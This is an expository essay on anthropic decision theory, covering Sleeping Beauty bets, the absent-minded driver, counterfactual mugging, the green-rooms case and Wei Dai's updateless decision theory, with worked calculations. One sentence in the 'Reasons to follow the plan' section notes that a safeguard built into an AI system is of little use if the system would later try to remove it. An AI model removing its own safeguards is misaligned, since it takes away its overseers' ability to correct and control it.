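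EDT alone may not be to blame. On Sunday, Beauty could evaluate the plan of accepting the bet in every white or black room. That plan is equally likely to gain 18 or lose 24, for an average loss of 3, so EDT would tell her to reject it. She accepts in the white room only because she has used the colour to rule out a world before counting her choices elsewhere.

### The version of halfing that suits EDT

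Oesterheld and Conitzer studied choices beyond betting in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022). A *de se* choice is one an agent makes from its own position, using beliefs about where it is. CDT with generalized thirding and EDT with generalized double halving are both compatible with the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues use the same two pairings to study how hard games of imperfect recall are to solve.

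Generalized double halving starts from each world's prior probability. The agent rules out the worlds in which it never has its present information, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and divides each world's probability among the locations where it has that information. Lewis's halfing gives a different result once Beauty knows what day it is.

Suppose the researchers always tell Beauty what day it is before offering the coupon. Monday's coupon is then worth 1/2 to someone planning on Sunday. A thirder and a double halfer will both pay up to 1/2 for it on Monday, but Lewis's halfer will pay at most 1/3, because that is her credence in tails. EDT doesn't help her, because there is only one Monday in each world. Draper and Pust used this difference to construct a Dutch book. For example, a bookmaker could sell her a bet on tails for 0.50 on Sunday and, after telling her that it is Monday,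 a bet on heads for 0.60. She would pay 1.10 in total, and exactly one of the bets would pay 1.

Double halving works with EDT because what an agent does in a situation can't affect whether it reaches that situation. Changing its response can therefore change the value of its plan only in worlds where the situation arises. Double halving keeps the prior proportions between those worlds, and EDT counts everything that happens in each of them. So the response that looks best to the agent is also the one that most improves its plan, as long as its responses to other situations stay the same. The driver reaches at least one intersection every night, so under EDT with double halving he again maximizes $4p - 3p^2$ and continues with probability 2/3, as he planned in the bar.

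The driver assigns the whole night's payoff to each intersection, so it makes no difference how he divides the night's probability between them. This pairing therefore uses the probabilities of worlds but doesn't depend on the probabilities of locations within a world. CDT with thirding does depend on them, because the driver considers what his present choice would cause at each intersection.

Keeping the other responses the same also protects this form of EDT from Conitzer's Dutch book. If Beauty plans to refuse in the black room, and still expects to do so whatever she chooses in the white room, then accepting in the white room is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and she refuses. Conitzer finds this way of avoiding the Dutch book implausible. The guarantee applies to agents whose choice in one situation is no evidence about their choices in others, which is a substantial restriction on a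 theory that treats acts as evidence.

### Additive problems and Shaw's game

The coupon bet is one of Conitzer's additive games, in which Beauty's choices at different awakenings don't interact. He proves that a thirder who follows CDT always does best in these games. The expected total payoff is the sum of the payoffs at each awakening, weighted by the prior probability of that awakening's world. Among awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, a thirder's credences are proportional to these weights, so the act that looks best to her when she wakes up also adds most to the expected total. A halfer gives too little weight to each awakening in a world that has many. Suppose that pressing Left pays 3 at a heads awakening and pressing Right pays 2 at each tails awakening. Under CDT, a halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right has an expected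 total of 2, compared with 1.5 for always pressing Left.

James Shaw (2013) described a game that seems to favour halfers. If a fair coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once and gets \$400 for pressing Left or \$200 for pressing Right. If it lands tails, she wakes on four days and gets a single payment at the end:

- \$100 if she always pressed Left
- \$200 if she always pressed Right
- \$200 if she pressed Left on Monday and Right at least once later
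- \$100 if she pressed Right on Monday and Left at least once later

She can't randomize, and she is convinced that people make the same choice at all their awakenings. Always pressing Left is worth \$250 on average, and always pressing Right is worth \$200.

A thirder gives each of the five possible awakenings a credence of 1/5. If she follows CDT and expects to press Left on any other days, pressing Left now is worth \$160 and pressing Right is worth \$180, because Right raises the payment on three of the four tails days. If she expects to press Right on the other days, Left is worth \$180 and Right \$200. Either way she presses Right and ends up with \$200. Following EDT doesn't help, because always pressing Left then seems to be worth 1/5 × \$400 + 4/5 × \$100 = \$160, and always pressing Right \$200. A halfer presses Left under either theory.

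Conitzer replies that the game is not additive, so a bad result doesn't show that the thirder's credences are wrong. His own game of Three Awakenings has no coin toss and no dispute about credences, but a follower of CDT still chooses the worse button. The ban on randomizing also matters in Shaw's game. If $p$ is the probability of pressing Left, a plan is worth

$$150 + 100p + 50\left(p - p^4 + (1-p)^4\right)$$

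dollars. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.91, where it is slightly more than \$252. A thirder who follows CDT has no reason to depart from that plan if she already has it. However, she could also get stuck on always pressing Right, because pressing Left a little more often would make that plan worse. Shaw's game therefore shows a real weakness in choosing one act at a time under CDT, but it isn't good evidence for halfing.

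### Treating a prediction as a possible location

CDT with thirding can also recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the agent thinks it might be in the predictor's simulation and cares about the money in the real boxes even if it is simulated. If the agent is equally likely to be simulated or real, one-boxing is better in expectation by 0.5 × \$1,000,000 − 0.5 × \$1,000 = \$499,500.

Cooper and colleagues asked how far this approach extends. They imagine that the predictor that is right three times in four first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability ½. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. A one-boxer will then find the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ = 0.75, and a two-boxer will find it with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25.

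The agent's position is now like Beauty's. It makes one choice on heads and two on tails, and it can't tell them apart. A thirder gives each of the three locations a credence of 1/3, so the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times \$1{,}000 \approx \$332{,}667.$$

The agent can expect to make 1.5 choices. Multiplying the advantage by 1.5 gives \$499,000, which is the difference between the value of planning to one-box (\$750,000) and planning to two-box (\$251,000). A halfer who follows CDT has a credence of only 1/4 in being the simulation. They will still one-box here, but they will two-box if the transparent box holds \$400,000, because \$400,000 × 3/4 is more than \$1,000,000 × 1/4. One-boxing is still the better plan in that case, at \$750,000 against \$650,000, and a thirder who follows CDT will choose it.

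We can also model the same predictor as always simulating the agent once, then filling the box with probability 0.75 if the simulation one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. The agent now has two possible locations and assigns each a credence of 1/2. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of the million by only 0.5, so the overall advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × \$500,000 − 0.5 × \$1,000 = \$249,500. Multiplying this by the number of choices, two, gives \$499,000, as before. Cooper and colleagues show that the plans CDT accepts don't depend on which of these models the agent uses. But the agent's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 in the earlier model and 1/2 in this one, and we can't tell from the predictor's record which is right.

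Some cases need several simulations. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with amnesia in between, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora stays silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability $p$, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

Theodora could simulate Dorothea three times on each occasion, then follow the majority of the simulations with probability 5/6 and do the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should have a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. With that credence, CDT permits her best plan, which is to stay silent about 88% of the time. It also permits always testifying, which is slightly worse.

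In their general result, Cooper and colleagues let the agent give some credence to being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its plan, even if that part is not an explicit simulation. This credence is proportional to how often the part acts, multiplied by a weight for how strongly it responds to changes in the plan. The agent also takes into account that its act may have only a partial or altered effect there. If the dependence is differentiable (has a well-defined slope everywhere) and the parts randomize independently each time they act, CDT accepts exactly those plans that no small change would improve at a steady rate. The best plan is always one of them.

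Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, even if nobody is simulating the agent. This is harder to believe when the prediction is based on DNA than when it comes from a detailed simulation. They say they are looking for beliefs that justify good plans. But they choose the weights to match the slope of the plan's value, so it is not surprising that the beliefs lead to the right decision.

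### Why the approach fails when the dependence jumps

No reasonable choice of credences works for every problem in which the dependence is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example about a bottle of wine. The day before the agent receives the wine, a predictor poisons it if the agent's plan gives any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best plan is never to drink.

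Suppose the agent has that plan and considers a single choice. If it is the predictor's model of the agent, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink the wine either way. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking it would gain 1. So drinking looks better under CDT as long as the agent has any credence in being real. The agent would abstain if its credence in holding a poisoned bottle were above 1/101, but it never holds one if it follows its plan. Cooper and colleagues rule out theories that give credence to situations that never occur under the agent's plan.

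The one-choice test fails here because the two locations interact. If the agent drinks with probability $d$ and the predictor poisons the wine with probability $f$, the expected value is

$$d(1-f) - 100df = d - 101df.$$

Because $f$ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $d$ is above 0, even the smallest chance of drinking changes the plan's value from 0 to $-100d$, while an agent that considers one location at a time expects to gain. If $f$ instead rose smoothly from 0 as $d$ increased from 0, the term $101df$ would be roughly proportional to $d^2$, and the agent could ignore it for small enough changes.

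## When updating on evidence agrees with the best plan and when it does not

Using evidence to rule out worlds is usually harmless. In Conitzer's example, however, Beauty wakes in a white room, uses the colour to rule out a world, and then loses money to a bookmaker. The proof that ruling out worlds is harmless relies on assumptions that can fail when a predictor is involved or when several people decide in the same world.

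### Why updating usually finds the best plan

Let $P(w)$ be the prior probability of world $w$, and let $E(w)$ be the observation that the agent makes in it. Assume that the agent makes exactly one observation in each world, so that the observations sort the worlds into separate groups. A plan $f$ assigns an act $f(E)$ to each observation $E$. Assume also that the payoff in a world depends only on what that world is like and on the act the agent takes there. The value of the plan is then

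$$V(f) = \sum_w P(w)\,U(w, f(E(w))) = \sum_E \, \sum_{w \in E} P(w)\,U(w, f(E)).$$

The second form groups the worlds by observation. Each act $f(E)$ appears in only one inner sum, so the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. If $E$ has a positive prior probability, its inner sum equals

$$P(E) \sum_{w \in E} P(w \mid E)\,U(w, f(E)).$$

The factor $P(E)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so the act that maximizes the inner sum also has the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities. An agent that conditionalizes will therefore do what the best plan prescribes for its observation, without having to work out the rest of the plan.

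In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) traces this argument to Savage (1954), Good (1967) and Brown (1976). In one of his examples, a meteorologist called Condi is tracking a hurricane. Her credences are 60% that it will hit Panama City, 20% Pensacola, 15% Mobile and 5% Biloxi. Only the first two towns are in Florida, and a friend is about to tell her whether the hurricane hit Florida. Suppose she must then send a repair crew to one town, and gains 1 if the hurricane hit that town.

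If she plans ahead, sending the crew to Panama City after "Florida" would add 0.60 to the value of her plan, and Pensacola would add 0.20. After the other answer, Mobile would add 0.15 and Biloxi 0.05. Her best plan is therefore Panama City after "Florida" and Mobile after the other answer, which is worth 0.75. If she waits and updates, she will pick the same towns. Updating divides the first pair of numbers by 0.8 and the second pair by 0.2, so she will favour one town over the other by 75% to 25% after either answer, and neither ranking changes.

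The agent can also make many choices in one world, as long as it remembers what it has seen and the payoffs add up. Dai gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced updateless decision theory. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability $x$ that the ball will be red. It scores $\log_2 x$ if the ball is red and $\log_2(1-x)$ if it is white, and nobody puts the balls back. Consider the plan's entry for one particular history of draws, $h$, after which a fraction $q$ of the remaining balls are red. That entry contributes

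$$P(h)\left[q \log_2 x + (1-q)\log_2(1-x)\right],$$

which is highest at $x = q$. The best plan is therefore to state 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers, although the agent found them by scoring whole plans and never revised its prior.

Greaves and Wallace argued in 2006 that conditionalizing is also the best plan for accuracy. Here the "act" is adopting a credence, and the payoff is the credence's accuracy. The measure of accuracy must be one by which anyone with credence $q$ expects $q$ to do better than any other number, as with the logarithm above or Kierland and Monton's squared distance.

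### A sure loss for Condi

Someone who plans to update in some other way can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose Condi plans to have a credence of only 70% in Panama City after hearing "Florida". A bookmaker who knows this sells her a \$75 ticket that pays \$100 if the hurricane hit Panama City, with a refund if it missed Florida. He also offers a side bet in which she wins \$1 if it hit Florida and loses \$4 if it didn't. Both are fair by her current credences. If the friend says "Florida", the bookmaker buys the ticket back for \$70, which is fair by her new credence. She loses \$5 on the ticket and wins \$1 on the side bet, so she is \$4 poorer. If the friend gives the other answer, she is also \$4 poorer, because the ticket is refunded but she loses the side bet.

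The general theorem, which Pettigrew attributes to de Finetti, says that an agent who plans a definite response to each piece of evidence is open to a loss like this if and only if those responses differ from conditionalization. The theorem assumes that the agent learns something with certainty, that it already had an opinion about what it learns, and that the things it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

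The last assumption is the one that matters for Beauty. In Technicolor Beauty, a tails world contains an awakening with red paper and another with blue, so the same world belongs to two groups. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow stresses that the theorem for conditionalization assumes that an agent who might learn $e$ could not instead have learned something else consistent with $e$. He argues that this assumption can't be relaxed.

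*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) describes two kinds of problem that ordinary updating can't handle. In one, the player forgets things and may return to the same state of information, as Beauty and the absent-minded driver do. In the other, what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots" respond to the player's strategy for a situation even if that situation never arises. A player who forgets nothing and faces only chance can always find the best plan by updating and working backwards from the last choice, even if the payoffs aren't additive.

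### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the best-known case of the second kind. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for \$100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you \$10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

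Let $a$ be 1 if your plan is to pay when asked and 0 if it is to refuse. Judged before the toss, the plan is worth

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(-100a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000a) = 4{,}950a,$$

so paying is better by \$4,950. After updating on tails, you are left with the first term, and paying just loses you \$100. The proof doesn't apply because the payoff in the heads world depends on your response to being asked for money, and nobody asks you for money in that world. Updating removes a world whose payoff your act still determines (or would have determined, as someone who doubts the plan might say).

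If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit \$1,000 if you refused. Nesov rules this out by having you hear of the game only after the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* therefore raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. The 0.5 is a credence you can imagine having had before the coin landed, but you never had it.

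Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay Omega. One argued that if Omega had appeared after heads and said that you were getting nothing because you would have refused to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Both meetings were equally likely, the commenter reasoned, so you should want to be that sort of person now. Another replied that they are no longer equally likely, since the coin has landed. A third described a neighbour, Bob, who pays \$100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a \$10,000 lottery while you are out, and asks for his money back when the ticket loses. Someone answered that you owe him the \$100 because the ticket was worth \$5,000 when he bought it. But Bob's case differs from Omega's, because you will see Bob again and nothing in the story makes his giving you the prize depend on your willingness to repay him.

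The advantage of planning to pay depends on your prior over situations as well as on the coin. One commenter invented No-mega, who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, a plan to pay is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and a plan to refuse is worth $10{,}000p$. Refusing is better when $p$ is above about 33%, so paying is still the better plan for someone who thinks that predictors like No-mega are much rarer than predictors like Omega.

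In a symmetric version, Omega asks for \$100 however the coin lands, and pays \$10,000 if you would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays makes \$9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. A follower of EDT who updates could also pay, if she treats her choice as evidence of what she would have done after the other result. Omega could weaken that connection by asking for \$200 instead of \$100 after tails. If she then saw no connection and refused after either result, she would do worse than the payer however the coin landed, which is a stronger objection than doing worse on average.

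### The green rooms

A case from 2009 involves no predictor. While you sleep, an experimenter tosses a coin and makes twenty copies of you. (The original used an unknown binary digit of pi instead of a coin.) If the coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether he should pay \$1 to each person in a green room and take \$3 from each person in a red room. He will do this only if they all say yes. You care equally about all twenty, and you wake in a green room.

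| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| People who decide | 18 | 2 |
| Total payoff if they all say yes | 18 − 6 = +12 | 2 − 54 = −52 |
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence on seeing green | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Payoff per decider | +0.67 | −26 |

In advance, a plan to say yes is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −\$20. After you see green, you think heads is nine times as likely as tails, so saying yes seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +\$5.60. Halfers and thirders agree on the 90% probability of heads, because both worlds contain twenty people. Only a double halfer stays at 1/2, because somebody was going to see green either way.

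The updated calculation counts each world's total payoff once for every person who decides in it. Eighteen people in the heads world each credit their answer with the full \$12, while only two in the tails world hold themselves to account for the full \$52. Bostrom suggested a remedy, which is to treat each decider as responsible for only a share of the result. Dividing by the number of deciders gives

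$$0.9 \times \frac{12}{18} - 0.1 \times \frac{52}{2} = 0.60 - 2.60 = -2.$$

The answer is now no, as it was in advance. On average, ten people decide, and ten times −\$2 is −\$20, the value of the plan. The division works because the credence in each world after seeing green is proportional to that world's prior probability times its number of deciders, and dividing the payoff by the number of deciders cancels that factor.

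The \$5.60 does have a correct use. Suppose that everyone in a green room says yes with probability $p$. The plan is then worth

$$V(p) = 6p^{18} - 26p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 0$. At $p = 1$ its slope is 108 − 52 = 56, and dividing by the ten expected deciders gives 5.60. So if all the others are going to say yes, a single refusal really would lose \$5.60 on average, by the refuser's own credences. A thirder who follows CDT could get stuck on saying yes for this reason, as Conitzer's Beauty did in Three Awakenings. A follower of EDT goes wrong more directly, because she takes the \$5.60 to be what she gains if everyone says yes.

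The same problem arises without copying. Twenty people who have talked beforehand could each draw and keep a marble from a bucket that is equally likely to contain 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red. The experimenter then asks everyone holding a green marble the same question. Someone who draws green should surely be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green, but the group should have agreed to say no. The credence is fine, and the mistake is to multiply it by the payoff for the whole group.

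If the experimenter instead picks one of the twenty at random and asks only that person, and only if their marble is green, the group should agree to say yes. The plan is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{18}{20} \times 12 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{20} \times 52 = \$2.80.$$

There is now at most one decider in each world, so the proof applies, and the person who decides can rely on the \$5.60. (The plan is worth half as much because there is only an even chance that anyone gets asked.)

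You can refuse the bet in a green room without caring about worlds you have ruled out, since both worlds contain green rooms and either could be yours. Counterfactual mugging is harder, because all of the plan's gain occurs in a world you know is not actual.

### Reasons to follow the plan

Most people in this dispute accept that an agent should bind itself to the best plan if it gets the chance. Before the toss, even an agent that always updates expects to gain \$4,950 by committing to pay. If it can modify itself and foresees problems like this one, it will make itself stop updating in them. The green-room case first appeared as an argument of this kind against updating on the colour of one's room, since a procedure seems defective if following it leads an agent to replace it. Several readers replied that the 90% was right and that the mistake was elsewhere in the calculation. In *Understanding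 Trust*, Demski uses "tiling" to mean the persistence of an agent's properties over time, and sketches conditions for it in several versions of updateless decision theory. He is interested in tiling for a practical reason, which is that a safeguard built into an AI system is of little use if the system would later try to remove it.

The gain from committing doesn't explain why an agent that never committed should pay. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) separates this reason for following updateless decision theory (UDT) from three others that people often conflate with it.

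An agent that commits in general terms will do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to when it committed. It has no reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem, meaning that Omega asked for the money before the agent made any such commitment. Its behavior also depends on the decision theory it started with. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent committed but asks for the money afterwards. An agent that started with CDT refuses, because its commitment didn't cause the prediction. An agent that started with EDT may pay, because its commitment is evidence about what Omega predicted.

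Someone might also pay because she cares about what happens in the heads world, perhaps because she thinks it exists as much as this one does. This reason applies even to an agent that was born into the problem, although not to one that follows orthodox CDT. It seems to fail if Omega bets on the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin flip, since it is hard to care about a world where the digit is different if no such world could exist.

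Another argument for paying is that Omega may be predicting your choice by simulating you, so you could be the simulation, and paying could earn the real you \$10,000. Followers of CDT can also use this argument, but it requires doubting Omega's statement that the coin landed tails. It also works only if the simulation shares your aims. If you want paperclips, Omega could learn how you reason by simulating a version of you that wants staplers, and that version would have no reason to give anything up for your sake.

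The last route is to reject every theory that updates, mainly because anthropic reasoning (drawing conclusions about the world from one's own place in it) is so dubious and exposes people to Dutch books. According to the 2023 post, most of the strength of the case for UDT comes from this argument. But an agent that takes this route still needs a prior, and rejecting the alternatives doesn't provide one.

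Some of the resistance to paying Omega may come from presenting it as a rule for rational choice. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the same recommendations but treats paying as closer to "cooperating with your past self", which makes it more like keeping a promise than making an investment. That fits an agent with a past self who would have wanted the deal, but someone born into the problem has to imagine both the past self and the promise.

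### Reasons to keep updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) accepts that commitments are valuable but denies that this implies anything about agents who haven't made one. Under EDT, an agent should take the best *available* act. If Beauty can commit to a plan before the experiment, doing so is an available act and lets her avoid the Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. If she can't, she later wakes up believing that tails is likely, and the second bet looks good given that belief. On this view, taking the second bet isn't a mistake just because the two bets together lose money. DiGiovanni writes that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

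A defender of the plan can reply that Beauty's later self will still predictably spoil what her earlier self did. Whether that is irrational depends on how seriously one takes a sure loss spread over time. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that an argument of the same form supports van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which has many convincing counterexamples. For instance, a woman who expects that tonight she will be drunk and sure she can drive shouldn't now be sure that she will be able to. Briggs proposed a test to separate the sound arguments from the unsound ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that the test fails.

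DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs because they lead to good bets. Thirding suits CDT and double halfing suits EDT, so someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her credence in heads to match her confidence in EDT. She would have to adjust it again if she came to care less about her copies. He can't think of any other subject where beliefs about the world should depend on one's values in this way. His *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) similarly criticizes starting with a verdict about what to do and using it to justify a theory of how to decide.

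His own case for updating starts from ordinary conditionalization. If $n(w)$ people exist in world $w$ and $n_x(w)$ of them observe $x$, then

$$P(\text{I observe } x \mid w) = P(\text{I exist} \mid w) \times \frac{n_x(w)}{n(w)}.$$

If your existence was guaranteed in any suitable world, the formula gives standard halfing. If the probability that you exist was proportional to the number of people, $n(w)$ cancels and the formula gives thirding. Either way, you should update on seeing green. The formula assumes that, given that you exist in $w$, you are equally likely to be any of the people in it. Double halfers deny this, and a commenter complained that DiGiovanni, who had called the assumption only "a plausible alternative", gave no argument for it.

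Refusing to update can also lead to a bad bet. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, God picks one of ten people at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Suppose everyone in red can take a bet that wins \$6 on heads and loses \$1 on tails. For each person, a plan to accept is worth ½ × 1/10 × 6 − ½ × 1 = −\$0.20. A double halfer in a red jacket still gives heads a credence of 1/2. If she were certain that the others would choose as she does, and cared about their money as much as her own, she would count ten losses on tails and refuse. But if she doubts that they will, or cares only about her own money, she may count little more than one loss, in which case she will accept. A thirder who counts only her own bet has a credence of 1/11 in heads and refuses.

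One critic compared thirding and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one adding the red before the blue and the other adding it after. Each recipe works alone, but following both adds too much red. DiGiovanni answered that thirding is a view about what to believe and EDT a view about what to do, so they aren't two ways of doing the same job. His answer is fair, but only for someone who did not set out to follow the best plan.

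Dai raised another problem in the comments. He argued that agents who foresee a conflict with their future selves will make those selves updateless if they can. Over time, almost all moments of agents' existence in the universe will then belong to agents that stopped updating long ago. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody would be doing it. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because those agents' predecessors had bound them to be updateless and he had no such predecessor.

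Dai replied that people can't appeal to a fixed decision theory here, because they can revise the ideas they act on. If DiGiovanni were one day persuaded to stop updating, he could judge plans by the prior he held then or by the one he held in 2024. He could even go back to the prior he held at fifteen, reasoning that his younger self failed to make the commitment only because he hadn't heard of the idea. DiGiovanni thought this would correct a mistake only from an imagined predecessor's standpoint, not from his own. Dai said he didn't know which prior would have the best philosophical support in the end.

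## How an updateless procedure works and which probabilities it uses

Whichever prior an agent starts from, it needs a way to use that prior to choose an act. Dai proposed one in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, about five months after Nesov described counterfactual mugging. People later called it updateless decision theory (UDT), though according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, that name doesn't appear in the post.

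### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision program, S, which can read its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and perceptions, and must return an output Y. To choose, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on X instead of another output.

One consequence is that every program that runs S on input X will get Y back, and its later steps may depend on Y. Other consequences are less direct. If a predictor has written a different program that always gives the same output as S, the agent also settles that program's output when it chooses the output of S, although neither program runs the other. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it.

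The algorithm has three ingredients:

- A list of world programs, $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, which represent the different ways the universe might be.
- A utility function $U$. Running a world program produces an execution history, which is a record of everything that happens in it. $U$ assigns a value to a whole list of histories, $E = (E_1, E_2, \ldots)$, with one history for each program.
- A "mathematical intuition" $M$, which estimates how the world programs would run if S returned a particular output.

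McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, writes $M(X,Y,E)$ for the probability that the programs would have the histories $E$ if S returned $Y$ on input $X$. The expected utility of the output is then

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

and the agent returns the output for which this is highest. Dai did not explain how the mathematical intuition would work. He also called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder, until somebody found the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

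The only probability in the formula is $M$, which is a probability over lists of histories given an output, not the probability that one world rather than another is actual. In Dai's examples, nothing in a world program is random, so its history follows logically from what S returns. An agent that could work out every consequence of an output would give probability 1 to a single list of histories. The agent needs values of $M$ between 0 and 1 only because it can't do all the mathematics.

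The odds of a coin toss are in $U$. Dai notes that if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each can represent them:

$$U(E) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of world $i$. These weights never change, whatever the agent observes. If a world program never runs S on input X, and doesn't depend on S's output on X in any other way, its history will be the same whatever the agent does now. That world adds the same amount to the score of every output, so the agent can ignore it without setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others.

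### Choosing a whole mapping

In 2010, Dai found a problem that this algorithm could get wrong. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other, and each gets \$10 if they choose differently.

Copy 1 considers what its own choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 also chooses B, and neither choice earns anything. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

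Some mathematical intuitions would avoid this. For example, $M$ could imply that the choices will differ if copy 1 chooses A or copy 2 chooses B, and will match otherwise. Then copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B. But whoever designed that $M$ would already have picked the plan and written it into the agent's beliefs.

The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his posts, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either \$10 or \$20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the opposite result. Asking for \$20 after either result is clearly the better plan. But if the agent's prior makes it confident that it would have asked for \$10 after the opposite result, whatever it asks for now, it will ask for \$10 now too.

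Dai's correction, known as UDT1.1, compares whole plans. Let $f$ be a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input. In McAllister's version, the mathematical intuition now takes a mapping in place of an input and an output:

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

The agent finds the best mapping, $f^*$, and returns $f^*(X)$. It uses the input $X$ only to look up the output that $f^*$ assigns to it. The numbered copies compare four mappings: both choose A, both choose B, or one chooses A and the other B, in either order. Only the two mappings in which they choose differently earn money. Because the copies run the same program, they break the tie between these two in the same way, and each does its part of the chosen mapping.

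The correction works easily because the copies share the same source code and preferences. Dai suspected that when agents don't share both, logical connections between their choices might not be enough to guarantee a good and fair result for everyone.

### Running the coupon bet

In the coupon bet, Beauty can pay $x$ at each awakening for a coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. A world program for it takes only a few lines:

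```
def P(coin):
    winnings = 0
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("awake") == "buy":
            winnings = winnings - x
    if coin == "tails":
        for day in ["Monday", "Tuesday"]:
            if S("awake") == "buy":
                winnings = winnings + 1 - x
    return winnings
```

The agent gives P("heads") and P("tails") a weight of 1/2 each. At a price of 0.60, if S returns "buy" on the input "awake", P("heads") returns −0.60 and P("tails") returns 0.80. Buying therefore scores ½ × (−0.60) + ½ × 0.80 = 0.10, compared with 0 for refusing, so Beauty buys. At a price of 0.75, buying scores −0.125, so she refuses. She is indifferent at a price of 2/3, as she was when she planned on Sunday.

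Beauty never calculates a probability that it is Monday, or that this is one of the tails awakenings. P("tails") runs S twice on the same input, and she counts what happens both times. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes her as acting as though it were both days until she learns which it is.

If the researchers tell her the day, the inputs become "Monday" and "Tuesday", and the plan has an entry for each. Both worlds run S on "Monday", and she will pay up to 1/2 then, as a thirder or a double halfer would. Only the tails world runs S on "Tuesday", so buying then adds ½ × (1 − $x$) to the plan's score, which is positive at any price below 1. An agent that updated on "Tuesday" would become certain of tails and also pay any price below 1. The updateless agent still gives heads a weight of 1/2, but its choice on Tuesday has no effect in the heads world.

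### The urn

Dai's urn example applies the same method to prediction. S states a probability of red before each draw. The world program takes a number that fixes the order in which the ten balls are drawn. The 10! possible orders have equal weight, and the input to S is the list of colours drawn so far. As before, under the best mapping, the probability S gives is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red.

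In Dai's printout of a sample run, only white balls are left after the seventh draw, and S states 0 from then on. Its total score is about −7.98. This mapping gets the same score whatever order the balls are drawn in, because the score is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities S gave to the colours drawn, and that product is always 1/252, as there are 252 equally likely colour sequences. Always stating 1/2 would score −10.

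The agent can find the best mapping without applying Bayes's rule. Dai suggests that it could generate many random functions from histories to predictions, calculate each one's average score over the possible orders, and keep the best. That function's predictions would be close to the Bayesian ones, so an observer who saw only the predictions could easily conclude that the agent was updating.

### Where a probability can enter

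| What the agent is uncertain about | Example | Does the procedure need a probability for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its location within a world | Whether it is Monday or Tuesday | No |
| Which world is actual | How the coin landed | Yes, as a world weight, if values add up across worlds |
| Chance events within a world | The order of the balls | Not separately, because the world weights can include it |
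| Logical facts | What a predictor's program will return | It depends on the version |

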